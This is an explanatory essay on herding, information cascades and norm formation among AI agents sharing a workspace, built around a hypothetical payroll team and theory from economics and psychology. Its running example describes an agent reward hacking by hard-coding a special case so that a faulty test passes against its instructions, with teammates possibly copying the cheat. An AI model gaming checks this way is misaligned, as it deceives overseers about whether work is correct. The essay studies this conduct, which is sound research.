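# Herding and norm formation among AI agents that share a workspace

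## Agents that can see each other's work

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps. It reads files, writes code, runs tests or sends messages, and checks the result before taking the next step. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a model plus a harness, the ordinary program that builds each prompt, carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results. Many agents now work in groups in a shared workspace, where each can read what the others have done. The workspace may be a code repository, a log of finished tasks, a message board or a common store of notes.

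Teams of agents that share a workspace can be large. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler in one repository over two weeks. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports on a team of 1,000 that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Both teams depended on agents building on one another's output. The same access also lets agents copy one another's choices, good or bad. Researchers have therefore begun to ask when and why agents in a group come to act alike, and whether a group that has gone wrong can recover.

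### One team, step by step

Suppose four coding agents, A, B, C and D, share a repository for a payroll program and are working on a function that counts the weekdays between two dates. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) uses a similar set-up for experiments on how cheating spreads through a team. Each agent works in a private copy of the code and can list, read and write files, run the visible tests, and submit its work with a note. A checking program then runs the tests on the submission and labels it accepted if it passes or rejected if it fails. The code and its label go into a record that every teammate can open. The agents also share a team chat.

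One of the tests expects 23 weekdays in March 2026, which has only 22, so every correct function fails it. The instructions forbid agents to "modify, delete or bypass tests" (Vaid's wording) or to write special cases for test inputs. An agent that cannot finish the task as specified should write ABORT and explain why.

A goes first. It reads its instructions, the existing code and the tests, and finds the record empty. It writes a sound function, sees the March test fail, and adds one line that returns 23 for exactly those dates. The program labels the submission accepted. B reads the same instructions and tests but doesn't read the record, and submits an honest function, which the program rejects. C opens the record, compares the two entries, and posts a message in the chat saying that the March test is wrong and that A's extra line breaks the rule. When D starts work, it can see the instructions,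 the code, the tests, an accepted cheat, a rejected honest attempt and C's complaint.

Commercial products show agents much the same material. According to *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, Anthropic's manual for a coding product, a new teammate loads the project's standing instructions and a prompt from the agent that leads the team. It does not receive the leader's conversation history, so it cannot learn the leader's reasons for a decision unless the leader wrote them down.

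Agents don't always read what they have access to. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents separate requests that touched the same code and, in some conditions, a channel for messages. The agents usually wrote to each other about the right things, but they often failed to read the messages in time, or at all. They also sometimes agreed on a design and then built something else. A warning in the chat may therefore fail because the recipient considered it and went ahead anyway, or because the recipient never opened it, and these failures need different remedies.

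### Influence that travels as text

Nobody trains D during the work, so its weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model responds, stay as they were when the company released it. D can learn from A only through text in its context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. Van Duijn and colleagues call language models memory-less functions and distinguish learning in training from learning at inference time, when someone uses the model, which is the only kind D can do.

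Because an agent's weights are fixed, what it learns from its teammates is easy to lose and easy to pass on. When D's session ends, a trick it found in the record is lost unless a file still contains it. Carlini's agents started each session in a fresh container with no context, so their instructions required them to keep long README and progress files. Every later agent that opens a file containing the trick can pick it up at once. Fixed weights also let researchers change one word in the record, run an identical agent again, and see whether it behaves differently, which they can't do with a human colleague.

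Shared channels differ in what they let an agent see. A repository contains the work itself, but developers often keep parallel agents apart there with git working trees. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes how each agent gets its own directory and branch over one common store, so that nobody overwrites a file that someone else is editing. This separates only the code. Agents may still share databases, network ports and outside services, and they encounter one another's code when the branches merge.

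Shared logs and task lists show agents which tasks others have claimed and how those tasks turned out. Carlini's agents claimed a task by writing a small text file into a common folder, and Martin's thousand agents used a database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. Seeing what others are doing can help a great deal. *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) found that a shared coordination log cut the share of work that merely redid a teammate's task from 78% to 0%, while useful output more than tripled.

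Messages between agents vary in how many agents they reach. In Anthropic's coding product, a message goes to one named teammate, so an agent that wants to warn everybody must write to each in turn. On a forum or message board, anyone who looks can read a post. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reviews a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents had such a board. Some workspaces also include agents that serve different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) mentions group food orders that several people's agents can add to, and office chat channels that agents from rival companies share.

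### Herding, cascades, conventions and norms

Suppose the payroll team faces a harmless choice between two date libraries, X and Y, instead of the faulty test. D times both libraries and finds that X is faster. This result is D's private signal, the evidence it has before it looks at what the others did. D then opens the record, sees that A, B and C all used Y, and uses Y because they did. This is **herding**, which means making the same choice as others because they made it. If D's timing had favoured Y and D had chosen Y for that reason, all four agents would have matched without D herding.

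Herding is the behavior of a single agent, while an **information cascade** is a state of a whole sequence of agents in which each follows the earlier choices regardless of its own evidence, so later choices add no information. If A and B picked Y based on their own timings, and C and D would have followed them regardless of theirs, the record shows four choices for Y but contains evidence from only two agents. Herding doesn't always produce a cascade. For example, D might lean on the record but still switch if it measured X as ten times as fast. Its choice of Y would then convey a little about what it measured.

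**Social learning** means acquiring behaviour by observing what others do and what happens to them. Suppose B's accepted work on an earlier task included a quick way to run only the tests that involve dates, and D starts doing the same. This is new behaviour for D, whereas in the library case it could already use both X and Y, and the record only led it to choose one over the other.

A **convention** is one of several workable ways of doing something, followed because others follow it. For example, the team writes dates with the year first. Putting the day first would work equally well, but mixing the two would cause serious errors. Mediratta and colleagues give an example of what happens without a convention, in which one agent writes a lookup function that returns a list, another writes code that expects a dictionary, and the two edits merge cleanly into a program that fails. D has a self-interested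 reason to follow the team's date format, since its own code breaks otherwise.

A **norm** is a rule of behaviour that members follow because they believe others follow it and expect them to do the same. Suppose everyone on the team asks a teammate to read new code before submitting it. This takes time, and D could skip it without breaking anything. If D complies anyway because the others do and would object if it didn't, it is following a norm. One way to test this is to edit the text about what D's teammates do and expect, then check whether D's behaviour changes. The test does not require settling whether D has beliefs in the sense that a person does. Psychologists use the term descriptive norm for what members of a group visibly do, as opposed to what someone has told them to do. The payroll team's instructions forbid special cases, but its record contains an accepted one, so what the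 team visibly does differs from what it was told to do.

That special case is a **cheat**, which is work that passes an automated check by means the instructions forbid. Researchers also call it reward hacking, which Vaid defines as earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. An agent can cheat without seeing another agent do it, as A did when the record was still empty. The acceptance label on A's entry means only that the code passed the tests. A teammate could easily take it to mean that A obeyed the rule, but the checking program doesn't test for that.

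### Bandura's theory of social learning

The psychologist Albert Bandura gave the best-known account of how people acquire behaviour by watching others. He argued that learning can occur without immediate reinforcement (EBSCO, *Social Learning Theory*), whereas behaviourists of the time put reward and punishment at the centre of learning. In a 1965 experiment, children watched a film of an adult attacking an inflatable doll. Some saw the adult rewarded at the end, some saw the adult punished, and some saw neither. Children who had seen the punishment imitated the attack less, but the difference disappeared when Bandura offered all the children treats for showing what the adult had done. This suggests that seeing the punishment had discouraged children from imitating the attack but had not stopped them from learning it.

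Bandura divided observational learning into four processes: attention, retention, reproduction and motivation. Attention comes first because an observer has to notice the behaviour. TECFA's *Social Learning Theory (A. Bandura)* lists distinctiveness, prevalence and usefulness among the things that attract attention, and Simply Psychology's *Albert Bandura's Social Learning Theory* adds the status of the person observed. For an agent such as D, attention requires at least opening the file. Experiments would be needed to test whether D then gives more weight to entries that are striking or that come from a senior teammate.

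Retention carries over least from people to agents. A person forms a mental representation of what they saw and rehearses it. Agent D has agent A's code word for word in its context window until the session ends, and after that only what the team has on file remains.

Agents have only a partial counterpart to reproduction, the ability to carry out what one has observed. D's programming skill comes from earlier training, and practice on the payroll project won't change its weights. D can still run its code and correct it when a test fails, much as a person corrects a movement. It may need little skill anyway, since A's entry contains working code. Where the cheat is harder to carry out, a low rate of copying can reflect difficulty as well as good alignment, a point that Vaid credits to Hu and colleagues (2026). Vaid considers difficulty an unlikely explanation in the newer experiments, where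 the one model that never cheated reported the faulty test every time it could see an accepted cheat.

Motivation is the process most relevant to the payroll team. Bandura recognised rewards that observers receive, rewards that they give themselves, and vicarious reinforcement, in which they see someone else rewarded or punished. The acceptance label closely resembles vicarious reinforcement, but it only changes the text D reads, so it cannot strengthen a habit in D the way a reward does in training. If the label influences D, it does so through dispositions that training left behind. Vaid points to one candidate, since developers train models to produce work that human evaluators prefer. D's own accepted submissions can serve as direct rewards in the same limited sense, as long as D can read them. Self-reward has no obvious counterpart in the record.

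Bandura's distinction between learning a behaviour and being willing to perform it applies rather well to agents. If a reviewer had rejected A's entry, D could still have learned from it exactly how to get past the March test. Vaid makes a similar distinction between a record that gives permission and one that supplies a method.

### Three explanations and a lone objector

Suppose D now submits the same special case for March 2026. The repository then contains two copies of the cheat, and no one can tell from the code how the second came about.

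D may be inferring what works from A's choice and the label on it, and weighing that evidence against its own reading of the calendar.

D may be obeying a group norm. In that case, it takes the record as a guide to what the team does and tolerates, and goes along even though it has no doubt that March has 22 weekdays.

Alternatively, the two agents may be alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that agents differ only in their context, scaffolding (the harness) and underlying model, so D might have written that line even without access to the record.

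These explanations can all hold in one team, but each gives a different reason to think C's complaint might influence D. C is an objector, meaning an agent that tells the others that what they are doing is wrong or forbidden. If D is drawing inferences, C has supplied a fact that D can check against a calendar. If D is following a norm, C's message is a sign that the team does not approve after all, though D also has an official-looking label suggesting otherwise. If the agents are alike, C's objection is a little surprising, but it is also encouraging because D should be able to recognize whatever led C to object.

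Anthropic found agents failing in two opposite ways. Some relied on a source that was feeding them lies. In group decisions, agents also tended to stay with what everyone already knew when a single member held the decisive fact. Making agents more willing to listen would help with the second problem but worsen the first. C happens to be right, but D has to weigh one chat message against an accepted entry. The practical question is whether an objection like C's can lead to self-correction, where a group recovers from a wrong choice without outside help, or whether someone outside the team has to step in.

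## The view that copying is sensible inference

In the payroll team's choice between date libraries X and Y, suppose that a timing test picks the faster library 70% of the time, and that A, B and C each ran one, followed its result and chose Y. D's own test favours X. Each test shifts the odds by a factor of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. D's test cancels one of the others, and the remaining two leave odds of about 5.4 to 1 in favour of Y. If D follows its own test anyway, it will pick the slower library about 84% of the time.

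Copying is therefore the right choice for D, even if D has no wish to conform. A test isn't better evidence just because D ran it, and reading the record takes much less time than running three more tests.

People gain from seeing others' choices even when those choices add nothing to the evidence in front of them. Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Imitation*, asked groups of eight to guess, over twenty rounds, whether an urn held mostly red or mostly green balls. Six in ten balls were the majority colour, and each participant drew one ball per round. Some groups saw everyone's draws, and others also saw everyone's past guesses. A perfect reasoner would ignore the guesses, because the draws already contain any information the guesses could reveal. Yet the groups that saw the guesses did about 5% better. They gained most when the draws were nearly even, picking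 the colour with more draws 79% of the time, against 73% in the groups that saw only draws. When the draws clearly favoured one colour, participants took little notice of one another.

If anything, people copy too little. Agranov and colleagues cite a 2010 analysis by Georg Weizsäcker, which pooled earlier experiments and found that people followed their own information more often than they should have. Later work with more data found a smaller bias in the same direction.

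### Two models from 1992

The opening example assumed that A, B and C each relied on its own test. Two papers published in 1992 analyze what happens when everyone instead copies sensibly and knows that the others do too.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, describes 100 people who arrive one by one at two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone knows that one restaurant, the favourite, has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, and all tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour the other restaurant, but the one person whose tip supports the favourite arrives first and goes in. The second person's tip and the first person's choice cancel out, so she falls back on the 51% and follows. She would have gone there whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was in. All 100 end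 up at the favourite, although the tips together make it practically certain that the other restaurant is better.

Nobody in this story reasons badly. The second person does what is best for her, but her choice hides her tip from 98 people who could have used it. Banerjee calls this loss the herd externality. If she had gone next door, the third person would have known her tip and followed it, and so would everyone after him.

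Banerjee's formal model has a whole line of options, only one of which pays. Each person receives a tip with probability α, and a tip is right with probability β. Later people see what earlier ones chose but can't tell who had a tip. Once two people have chosen the same option, the next person joins them unless her own tip matches something already on the record. The chance that nobody ever finds the right option, however many people take part, is

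(1 − α)(1 − β) / (1 − α(1 − β)).

In Banerjee's model, if half the people have tips and half the tips are right, there is a one in three chance that nobody chooses correctly. If people couldn't see each other's choices, a large enough crowd would almost certainly include somebody who chose correctly. Banerjee concludes that a group can do better if it keeps its first few members from seeing anyone else's choice.

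*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) uses a simpler model with two options and two possible signals. The model fits the payroll team well, and anyone can work through it by hand.

### Working the model

Let X be the faster library, and let p be the chance that an agent's own test is right. Agents choose in turn. Each sees the earlier agents' choices but not their test results, and tosses a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced.

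A follows its test. B can work out A's result from A's choice. If B's result agrees, B makes the same choice, and if it disagrees, the two results cancel and B tosses a coin. The chance that both choose X is therefore p × (p + (1 − p)/2), which simplifies to p(1 + p)/2. By the same reasoning, both choose Y with probability (1 − p)(2 − p)/2, and they split with probability p(1 − p). With p = 0.7, these chances are 59.5%, 19.5% and 21%.

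If A and B choose different libraries, their choices cancel out and C starts where A started. If they choose the same library, C copies them whatever its own test shows, because A's test certainly favoured that library and B's probably did. Later agents can then learn nothing about C's test from its choice, so D faces the same decision as C and also copies, as does every agent after it. This is the information cascade defined earlier. Until a cascade starts, each successive pair of agents has only a 21% chance of splitting, so the chance that ten agents choose without starting one is 0.21 to the fifth power, or about 0.04%.

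The chance of ending in a wrong cascade is the chance that a pair settles on Y, divided by the chance that a pair settles on anything:

(1 − p)(2 − p) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

With p = 0.7, that is 0.195/0.79, or 24.7%. The table compares this with other ways of deciding.

| Who decides | Chance of picking the slower library |
|---|---|
| One agent, by its own test | 30% |
| A late agent in a line of copiers | 24.7% |
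| The majority of 3 independent tests | 21.6% |
| The majority of 11 independent tests | 7.8% |
| The majority of 25 independent tests | 1.7% |

Copying helps the late agent, which would otherwise be wrong 30% of the time. But an agent that sees 999 earlier choices is still more likely to be wrong than a majority of three agents that chose independently. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) measure the gain from copying as a share of the gap between one signal's accuracy and perfect accuracy. In this model the share is always below half, and at p = 0.7 it is about 18%.

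### Why a long herd is easy to break

Two matching choices are about three times as likely when they are right as when they are wrong (0.595/0.195). After a hundred matching choices the odds are still 3 to 1, because no agent from C onwards added evidence. If an agent's own test points the other way, the odds fall to about 1.3 to 1 but still favour the shared choice, so the agent copies it.

Suppose someone publishes one more test result of the usual quality, and it goes against the herd. The odds fall to 1.3 to 1 for everyone. If the next agent's own test also goes against the herd, the odds drop to about 0.56 to 1 and the agent leaves. If its test supports the herd, it stays. Its choice therefore reveals its evidence again, however large the herd is. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that even a public signal slightly weaker than a private one is enough to have this effect.

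This fragility distinguishes cascades from other kinds of uniformity. When people conform because they fear punishment or need to match each other, each additional person who conforms makes the pattern harder to break.

Occasional public evidence can make the right cascade much more likely over a long sequence. With p = 0.75 and 1,000 deciders, the 1992 paper puts the chance of being in the right cascade at 81% if nobody publishes anything. An average of one published signal over the whole sequence raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

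But if a slightly better signal becomes public before anyone has chosen, every agent follows it, and the error rises from about 25% to nearly 30% because the whole outcome depends on that one signal. An agent with slightly better evidence than the others has the same effect if it goes first, so a team that lets its most capable model choose first may make more errors. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their 2021 survey that, according to the Talmud, judges of the ancient Hebrew high court voted in inverse order of seniority, which kept the others from deferring to the most respected judge.

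C's message in the payroll chat is a public signal of this kind. If the agents agree only because of a cascade, one credible objection should make them reconsider, no matter how many have copied A. The prediction fails if the other agents don't open the message or don't trust it as much as a test of their own.

### People in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran the first laboratory test of the theory, published in 1997. Six people took turns guessing which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each saw a private draw that pointed to the correct urn two times in three, and heard the earlier guesses. Cascades appeared much as the theory predicts, and Hung and Plott replicated them in *Information Cascades* (2001).

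Six decisions are too few to show whether a cascade lasts, so Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007), in *Self-Correcting Information Cascades*, ran sequences of 20 and 40 people. By their count, a cascade held to the end in 64% of Anderson and Holt's short sequences, but participants whose own draw contradicted the herd broke with it more than a quarter of the time. In the longer sequences, almost every cascade collapsed. Under the simple theory, nearly all cascades should form early and last, but only 25 of 322 did. A typical longer sequence went through three or more cascades.

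In 84% of cases, the person who broke a cascade held a draw that contradicted it, so the collapses were usually informative. When a wrong cascade broke, the next one was right more than 21% of the time, while fewer than 6% of broken right cascades gave way to wrong ones. The groups therefore became more accurate over time, but slowly, because most wrong cascades that broke formed again around the same wrong answer.

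Goeree and colleagues explain this with a model in which people make mistakes, and make them more often when a mistake costs little in expected winnings. Leaving a herd costs less for someone whose own draw contradicts it, so such people leave more often. Everyone else knows this, so they can infer at least a little about the draw behind each choice. In the model, beliefs then converge on the truth.

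Better private evidence made cascades last longer. In one extra session, where draws were right 75% of the time, cascades lasted to the end in 28 of 30 sequences. The formula gives a wrong cascade about 19% of the time at that accuracy, so wrong cascades should be somewhat rarer, but a group that enters one is less likely to get out.

### When wrong herds cannot last

Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed in 2000 that whether a wrong herd can last depends on how strong an individual's private evidence can be. If that strength is limited, the public odds can grow too strong for any single agent's evidence to outweigh, and the herd can stay wrong forever. If it is unlimited, some agent will eventually have evidence that outweighs the public odds and will break from the herd. The others can infer that its evidence was very strong, and a wrong herd eventually breaks up.

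When some agents might hold very strong evidence, a herd can still take a long time to break. Each agent that conforms adds a little support for the herd, since it evidently had no evidence strong enough to make it leave. The odds that the herd is right therefore keep rising as it grows, and later agents need stronger evidence to dissent. This makes a long herd harder to break than a young one, which is not true in the simple model.

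Finer choices can also help agents share evidence. If the agents wrote down their best estimate of the speed difference instead of choosing X or Y, later agents could recover the evidence behind each entry. Banerjee notes that herding disappears in a model of this type. But adding just one option can make herding worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider agents who lose more the further their choice lies from the truth, and who may choose 0, 1 or a midpoint of one half. With signals that are right 70% of the time, the first agent chooses the midpoint whatever its signal, and so does everyone after it, so no agent learns anything from the others' choices. A reviewer who can answer only "approve" or "reject" may therefore pass on more information than one who can also answer "unsure".

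Differences in taste have a similar benefit. In Goeree, Palfrey and Rogers's *Social learning with private and common values*, each person's payoff depends partly on a private preference. Someone with an unusual preference will sometimes choose differently from the crowd, so choices keep depending on private evidence, and under weak conditions a long enough sequence of choices reveals the truth.

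Coding agents can often get nearly conclusive evidence. Any agent can check the March test against a calendar, for example, but in a cascade it may have little reason to. Once A and B agree, a timing test with 70% accuracy wouldn't change D's choice of library, so the test is worth nothing to D, even if publishing the result would help every later agent. Sensible agents therefore gather too little private evidence when gathering it takes effort.

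### Copying when the world changes

Biologists and anthropologists have studied the similar problem of when natural selection would favour creatures that copy. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers modelled a population in which some members learn the best behaviour for themselves, which lowers their chances of surviving and reproducing. The rest avoid that loss by copying a random member of the previous generation. Now and then the environment changes and the old behaviour stops working.

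In a simple example, the right behaviour is worth 1, learning it reduces that payoff by 0.2, and the environment changes in 5% of generations. A learner always gets 0.8. A lone copier among learners averages 0.95, because it goes wrong only after a change. Copying therefore spreads, but copiers then increasingly copy one another and pick up outdated behaviour. When about 79% of the population copies, copiers also average 0.8, and neither type gains by switching. Copying has spread because it benefited individuals, but the group's average payoff is the same as when nobody copied. Biologists call this **Rogers' paradox**. It seems paradoxical because human culture has plainly done people a great deal of good.

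Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued in 1995 that the paradox arises only if individuals copy blindly. If they learn for themselves when the evidence is clear or easy to get, and copy only when it isn't, the population's average payoff rises. They avoid the hardest learning problems and copy answers from others who found the same problem easy. The participants in *Learning Through Imitation* did much the same, relying on one another almost only when their draws were close to even.

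In 2010, Luke Rendell and colleagues published the results of a computer tournament between 104 submitted strategies. The simulated world offered 100 behaviours with payoffs that changed over time. On each turn, an individual could try something new, observe someone else, or use a behaviour it already knew. The winning strategy learned almost entirely by observation. Copying did so well because individuals usually performed the best behaviour they knew, so observers saw behaviours that others had already selected for their payoffs.

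However, the strategies that ranked highest in the tournament tended to earn the lowest average payoffs when everyone in the population used the same strategy, because too few individuals were trying anything new. Banerjee's restaurant example shows the same conflict between what benefits the individual and what benefits the group.

A record of accepted submissions is also filtered, and its usefulness as a guide depends on the filter. On most tasks, code that passed the tests is a better model to copy than code picked at random. On the March task, however, the faulty test removes every honest attempt and leaves only submissions that cheat.

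### How well the model fits agents

The simple model assumes that agents' signals are independent, and that every agent knows how accurate the signals are and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising odds in light of evidence. AI agents fit none of these assumptions well.

Independence fails if the agents share errors, as copies of one model are likely to. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) studies freight markets in which language models act as the shippers. It notes that these agents share a prior instead of watching one another, so "the cascade is complete at t = 0". Shared tools can also cause shared errors. If A, B and C all used one flawed timing script, their three choices for Y count as a single test. If D wrote its own script, its contrary result should then bring the odds to even, not the 5.4 to 1 for Y calculated by assuming independence.

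D usually can't tell from the record whether A timed each library ten thousand times or guessed. A shared workspace can do better than the model if agents log their measurements along with their choices. Later agents can then combine the evidence itself, and in theory a long enough sequence of agents settles on the right answer.

A group can be more reliable when its agents slightly overestimate the accuracy of their own tests. Such agents follow their own test in a tie instead of tossing a coin. Two matching choices then always reflect two matching tests, and the chance of a wrong cascade falls from 24.7% to 15.5%.

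Copying can also be sensible in the theory's sense and still be the wrong thing to do. The acceptance label is excellent evidence that A's special case will pass the March test, so an agent that cares only about passing would make a correct inference by copying A.

People don't follow Bayes' rule closely either, and the consequences can be serious when several of them act at once. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018), whose work Agranov and colleagues review, had participants move four at a time. Those who moved together had all seen the same earlier choices, so their agreement partly reflected those choices, and a perfect reasoner would sometimes have gone against it. Participants rarely did, and on average they would have done better to ignore their predecessors. Large teams of agents also work in parallel, so counting shared evidence more than once could easily mislead them too.

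Experiments give some reason to doubt that language models copy as Bayesians would. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) found that agents in a search game copied neighbours' positions with little regard to payoffs, and that purpose-built Bayesian programs earned more from the same observations. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports that herds of language models correct themselves less well than human herds. However, *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) found that a previously reported herding effect shrank or vanished once agents had to infer others' views from conversation.

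If D copies because it is drawing inferences, it should copy less when its own test is more accurate, give less weight to teammates who used the same script, and stop copying once it can answer the question on its own. D can already count the weekdays in March and read the rule against special cases. If it still copies A's extra line, it may have inferred that the line will pass, but it cannot be relying on A to learn what is correct or what the instructions permit.

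## The view that agents follow the group's norms

On the norm view, agents copy one another because they take others' behavior as a sign of what the group expects or allows. For example, D can learn from A's accepted entry how seriously the team takes the rule against special cases.

There are good reasons for this view. Written rules rarely settle how members of a group should behave. For example, a project's instructions may require a comment on every function, even though half the functions its maintainers have accepted have none. A new programmer who follows the existing code instead is usually right, and a coding agent that does the same will produce work that fits in. Language models also learned to write from people who constantly adjust to those around them, so they have probably picked up some of that habit.

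If D is following a norm, better evidence about the calendar should have little effect on what it does, but learning that its teammates disapprove should have a large effect. The norm view and the inference view also differ on how much the number of agents matters. In a cascade, ten copies of A's line provide no more evidence that it is correct than two do, whereas ten agents doing the same thing are much better evidence of a norm than two.

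### Two kinds of expectation

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gave the best-known exact account of norms in *The Grammar of Society* (2005). In her account, people follow a social norm when they know that a rule applies to their situation and hold two beliefs that make them prefer to obey it. The first, an **empirical expectation**, is that enough others obey the rule. The second, a **normative expectation**, is that enough others think they ought to obey it and may punish them if they don't. If they lacked either belief, they would prefer not to obey.

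Much regular behaviour doesn't depend on others in this way. People carry umbrellas when it rains whatever their neighbours do, and someone with a firm moral objection to theft won't steal even if everyone else does. A convention such as the payroll team's date format does depend on others, but only on what they do, so it requires empirical expectations alone.

A researcher can use these two conditions to refine the test that edits what D reads about its teammates' code reviews. D would get one of four versions of the team's notes, which vary whether the others ask for reviews and whether they think everyone should. If D asks for a review only when both are true, it is following a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. If it asks in all four cases, it is following a rule of its own that doesn't depend on the team.

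In Bicchieri's account, a norm can also exist when nobody obeys it. Everyone may know the rule and be willing to follow it, but only if the others do. A team of agents could be in this state after one instance of cheating is accepted, with each agent willing to submit honest work if it believed its teammates would.

In 2009, Bicchieri and Erte Xiao tested what people do when the two expectations conflict, using a game in which one person decides how to divide money with a stranger. When what most others had done differed from what most thought right, participants followed what others had done. If agents behave similarly, a record full of cheating could easily outweigh a rule against it.

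### The littering experiments

Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) drew a similar distinction in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* and tested it in studies of littering. They contrasted the descriptive norm with the **injunctive norm**, which is what most people approve or disapprove of. According to the theory, both norms are usually present, and people act on whichever one has their attention.

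In the first experiment, researchers either cleaned the floor of a hospital garage or covered it with rubbish. As each of 139 people walked back to their car, they passed a stranger working for the researchers. Half the time the stranger dropped a handbill to draw attention to the floor. Each person then found a large handbill under their windscreen wiper. There were no bins, so they could only take it with them or drop it.

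An accident led to a later experiment in the garage. On a windy day the rubbish blew into a neat line against a wall, and almost nobody littered. The researchers guessed that the rubbish looked swept up, a sign that someone disapproved of littering. They repeated the experiment with 127 people, sweeping the litter into piles for some of them. The table gives the share of people who littered in each experiment.

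| State of the floor | Stranger walked past | Stranger dropped a handbill |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14% | 6% |
| Littered | 32% | 54% |
| Littered (repeat) | 33% | 45% |
| Litter swept into piles | 29% | 18% |

Seeing someone litter had opposite effects in different surroundings. Simple imitation can't explain this, since it would lead people to litter more whatever the floor looked like. Each difference between the columns is too small to be reliable on its own. The statistical support comes from the contrast between clean and dirty floors in the first experiment, and between swept and unswept floors in the second.

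Two more experiments varied the amount of litter already on the ground. On a path in an amusement park, 18% of visitors dropped a handbill when the ground was clean, 10% when one handbill already lay there, and about 40% when there were eight or sixteen. In a women's dormitory with 484 residents, 10.7% littered when the floor was clean, 3.6% when it held only a conspicuous piece of watermelon rind, and 26.7% when it was covered in rubbish. Cialdini and colleagues argued that one piece of litter draws attention to how clean everything else is.

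The last experiment varied the message on the handbill and kept the surroundings the same. When the message was a request not to litter, 10% of people dropped the handbill. The rate rose steadily as the topic became less related to littering, from recycling to switching off lights to voting, and reached 25% for an invitation to visit an art museum. Reminding people what others approve of can therefore reduce littering without any evidence of what others do. *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms*, a follow-up from 1993, found that such reminders reduced littering in both clean and dirty places. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Kallgren, Reno and Cialdini, 2000) reported three further experiments with 552 adults, in which people obeyed the norm against littering only when something had drawn their attention to it.

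Magnus Bergquist and colleagues repeated the work in 2021, and only part of it held up. According to FORRT's *A focus theory of normative conduct*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, people again littered less in clean places, but a single piece of litter made them litter more, not less. Verdugo-Lauterio, Degollado-Cohen and colleagues, in *Social Norms*, take the new result to mean that even one piece can lead people to break the rule. If a team of agents has one cheat in an otherwise honest record, the original finding suggests that the cheat might make honesty more conspicuous, while the replication suggests that it can lead other agents to cheat.

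The littering experiments are also compatible with the inference view. Cialdini and colleagues describe a descriptive norm as evidence: if everyone is doing something, it is probably sensible. They concede that one could explain their results without descriptive norms, but they don't think one could do so without injunctive ones. Litter swept into a pile shows only that somebody minds littering, not whether dropping a handbill is convenient.

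### Visible disorder

In *The Spreading of Disorder* (2008), Kees Keizer, Siegwart Lindenberg and Linda Steg reported six field experiments in the Dutch city of Groningen that tested whether seeing that others have broken one rule encourages people to break different ones. In an alley used for parking bicycles, 33% of cyclists dropped a flyer left on their handlebars when the walls were clean, and 69% did so when the walls had graffiti beside a sign forbidding it. Elsewhere, a fence with a narrow gap had signs forbidding people to lock bicycles to it or go through the gap. When four bicycles were locked to the fence, 82% of people went through, compared with 27% when the bicycles stood nearby but unlocked.

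The effect extended to theft. The researchers left an envelope containing a visible five-euro note sticking out of a letterbox. When the surroundings were clean, 13% of passers-by took it, compared with 27% when there was graffiti on the letterbox and 25% when there was litter on the ground. Graffiti is not evidence that stealing is sensible or that anyone nearby steals, so these results are harder to explain as copying than the littering results. The researchers propose that signs of disrespect for one norm weaken people's general concern to act appropriately.

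Other researchers have questioned the strength of the evidence and how to interpret it. Jelte Wicherts and Marjan Bakker published a severe critique of the methods and statistics in this line of work in 2014. A year later, Marc Keuschnigg and Tobias Wolbring reported three field experiments in which disorder again led people to break other rules, but only when little was at stake. They suggested that people treat disorder as a sign that nobody will punish them. People could draw that conclusion without changing their sense of what is proper.

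This means a cheat in the record might weaken agents' respect for rules that have nothing to do with tests. The human evidence is too mixed to predict how often that would happen.

### The naming game

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) tested how agents form conventions much more directly in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. They used the naming game, in which players try to choose the same name as a partner. In the main version, the players were 24 copies of one language model, and the names were ten letters. At each step the program picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter without knowing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't.

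Before each choice, an agent could see the letters that it and its partners had played in its last five games, and the points it had won or lost. It started with an empty memory. Its prompt described a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and did not mention a wider group, so nothing rewarded agreement beyond the pair.

With each of the four models, the whole group still settled on a single letter. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so within 15 population rounds, while Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. A population round gives each agent the same average number of games whatever the group's size. Groups of 200 agents converged about as quickly as groups of 24. Groups could also agree when choosing from all 26 letters.

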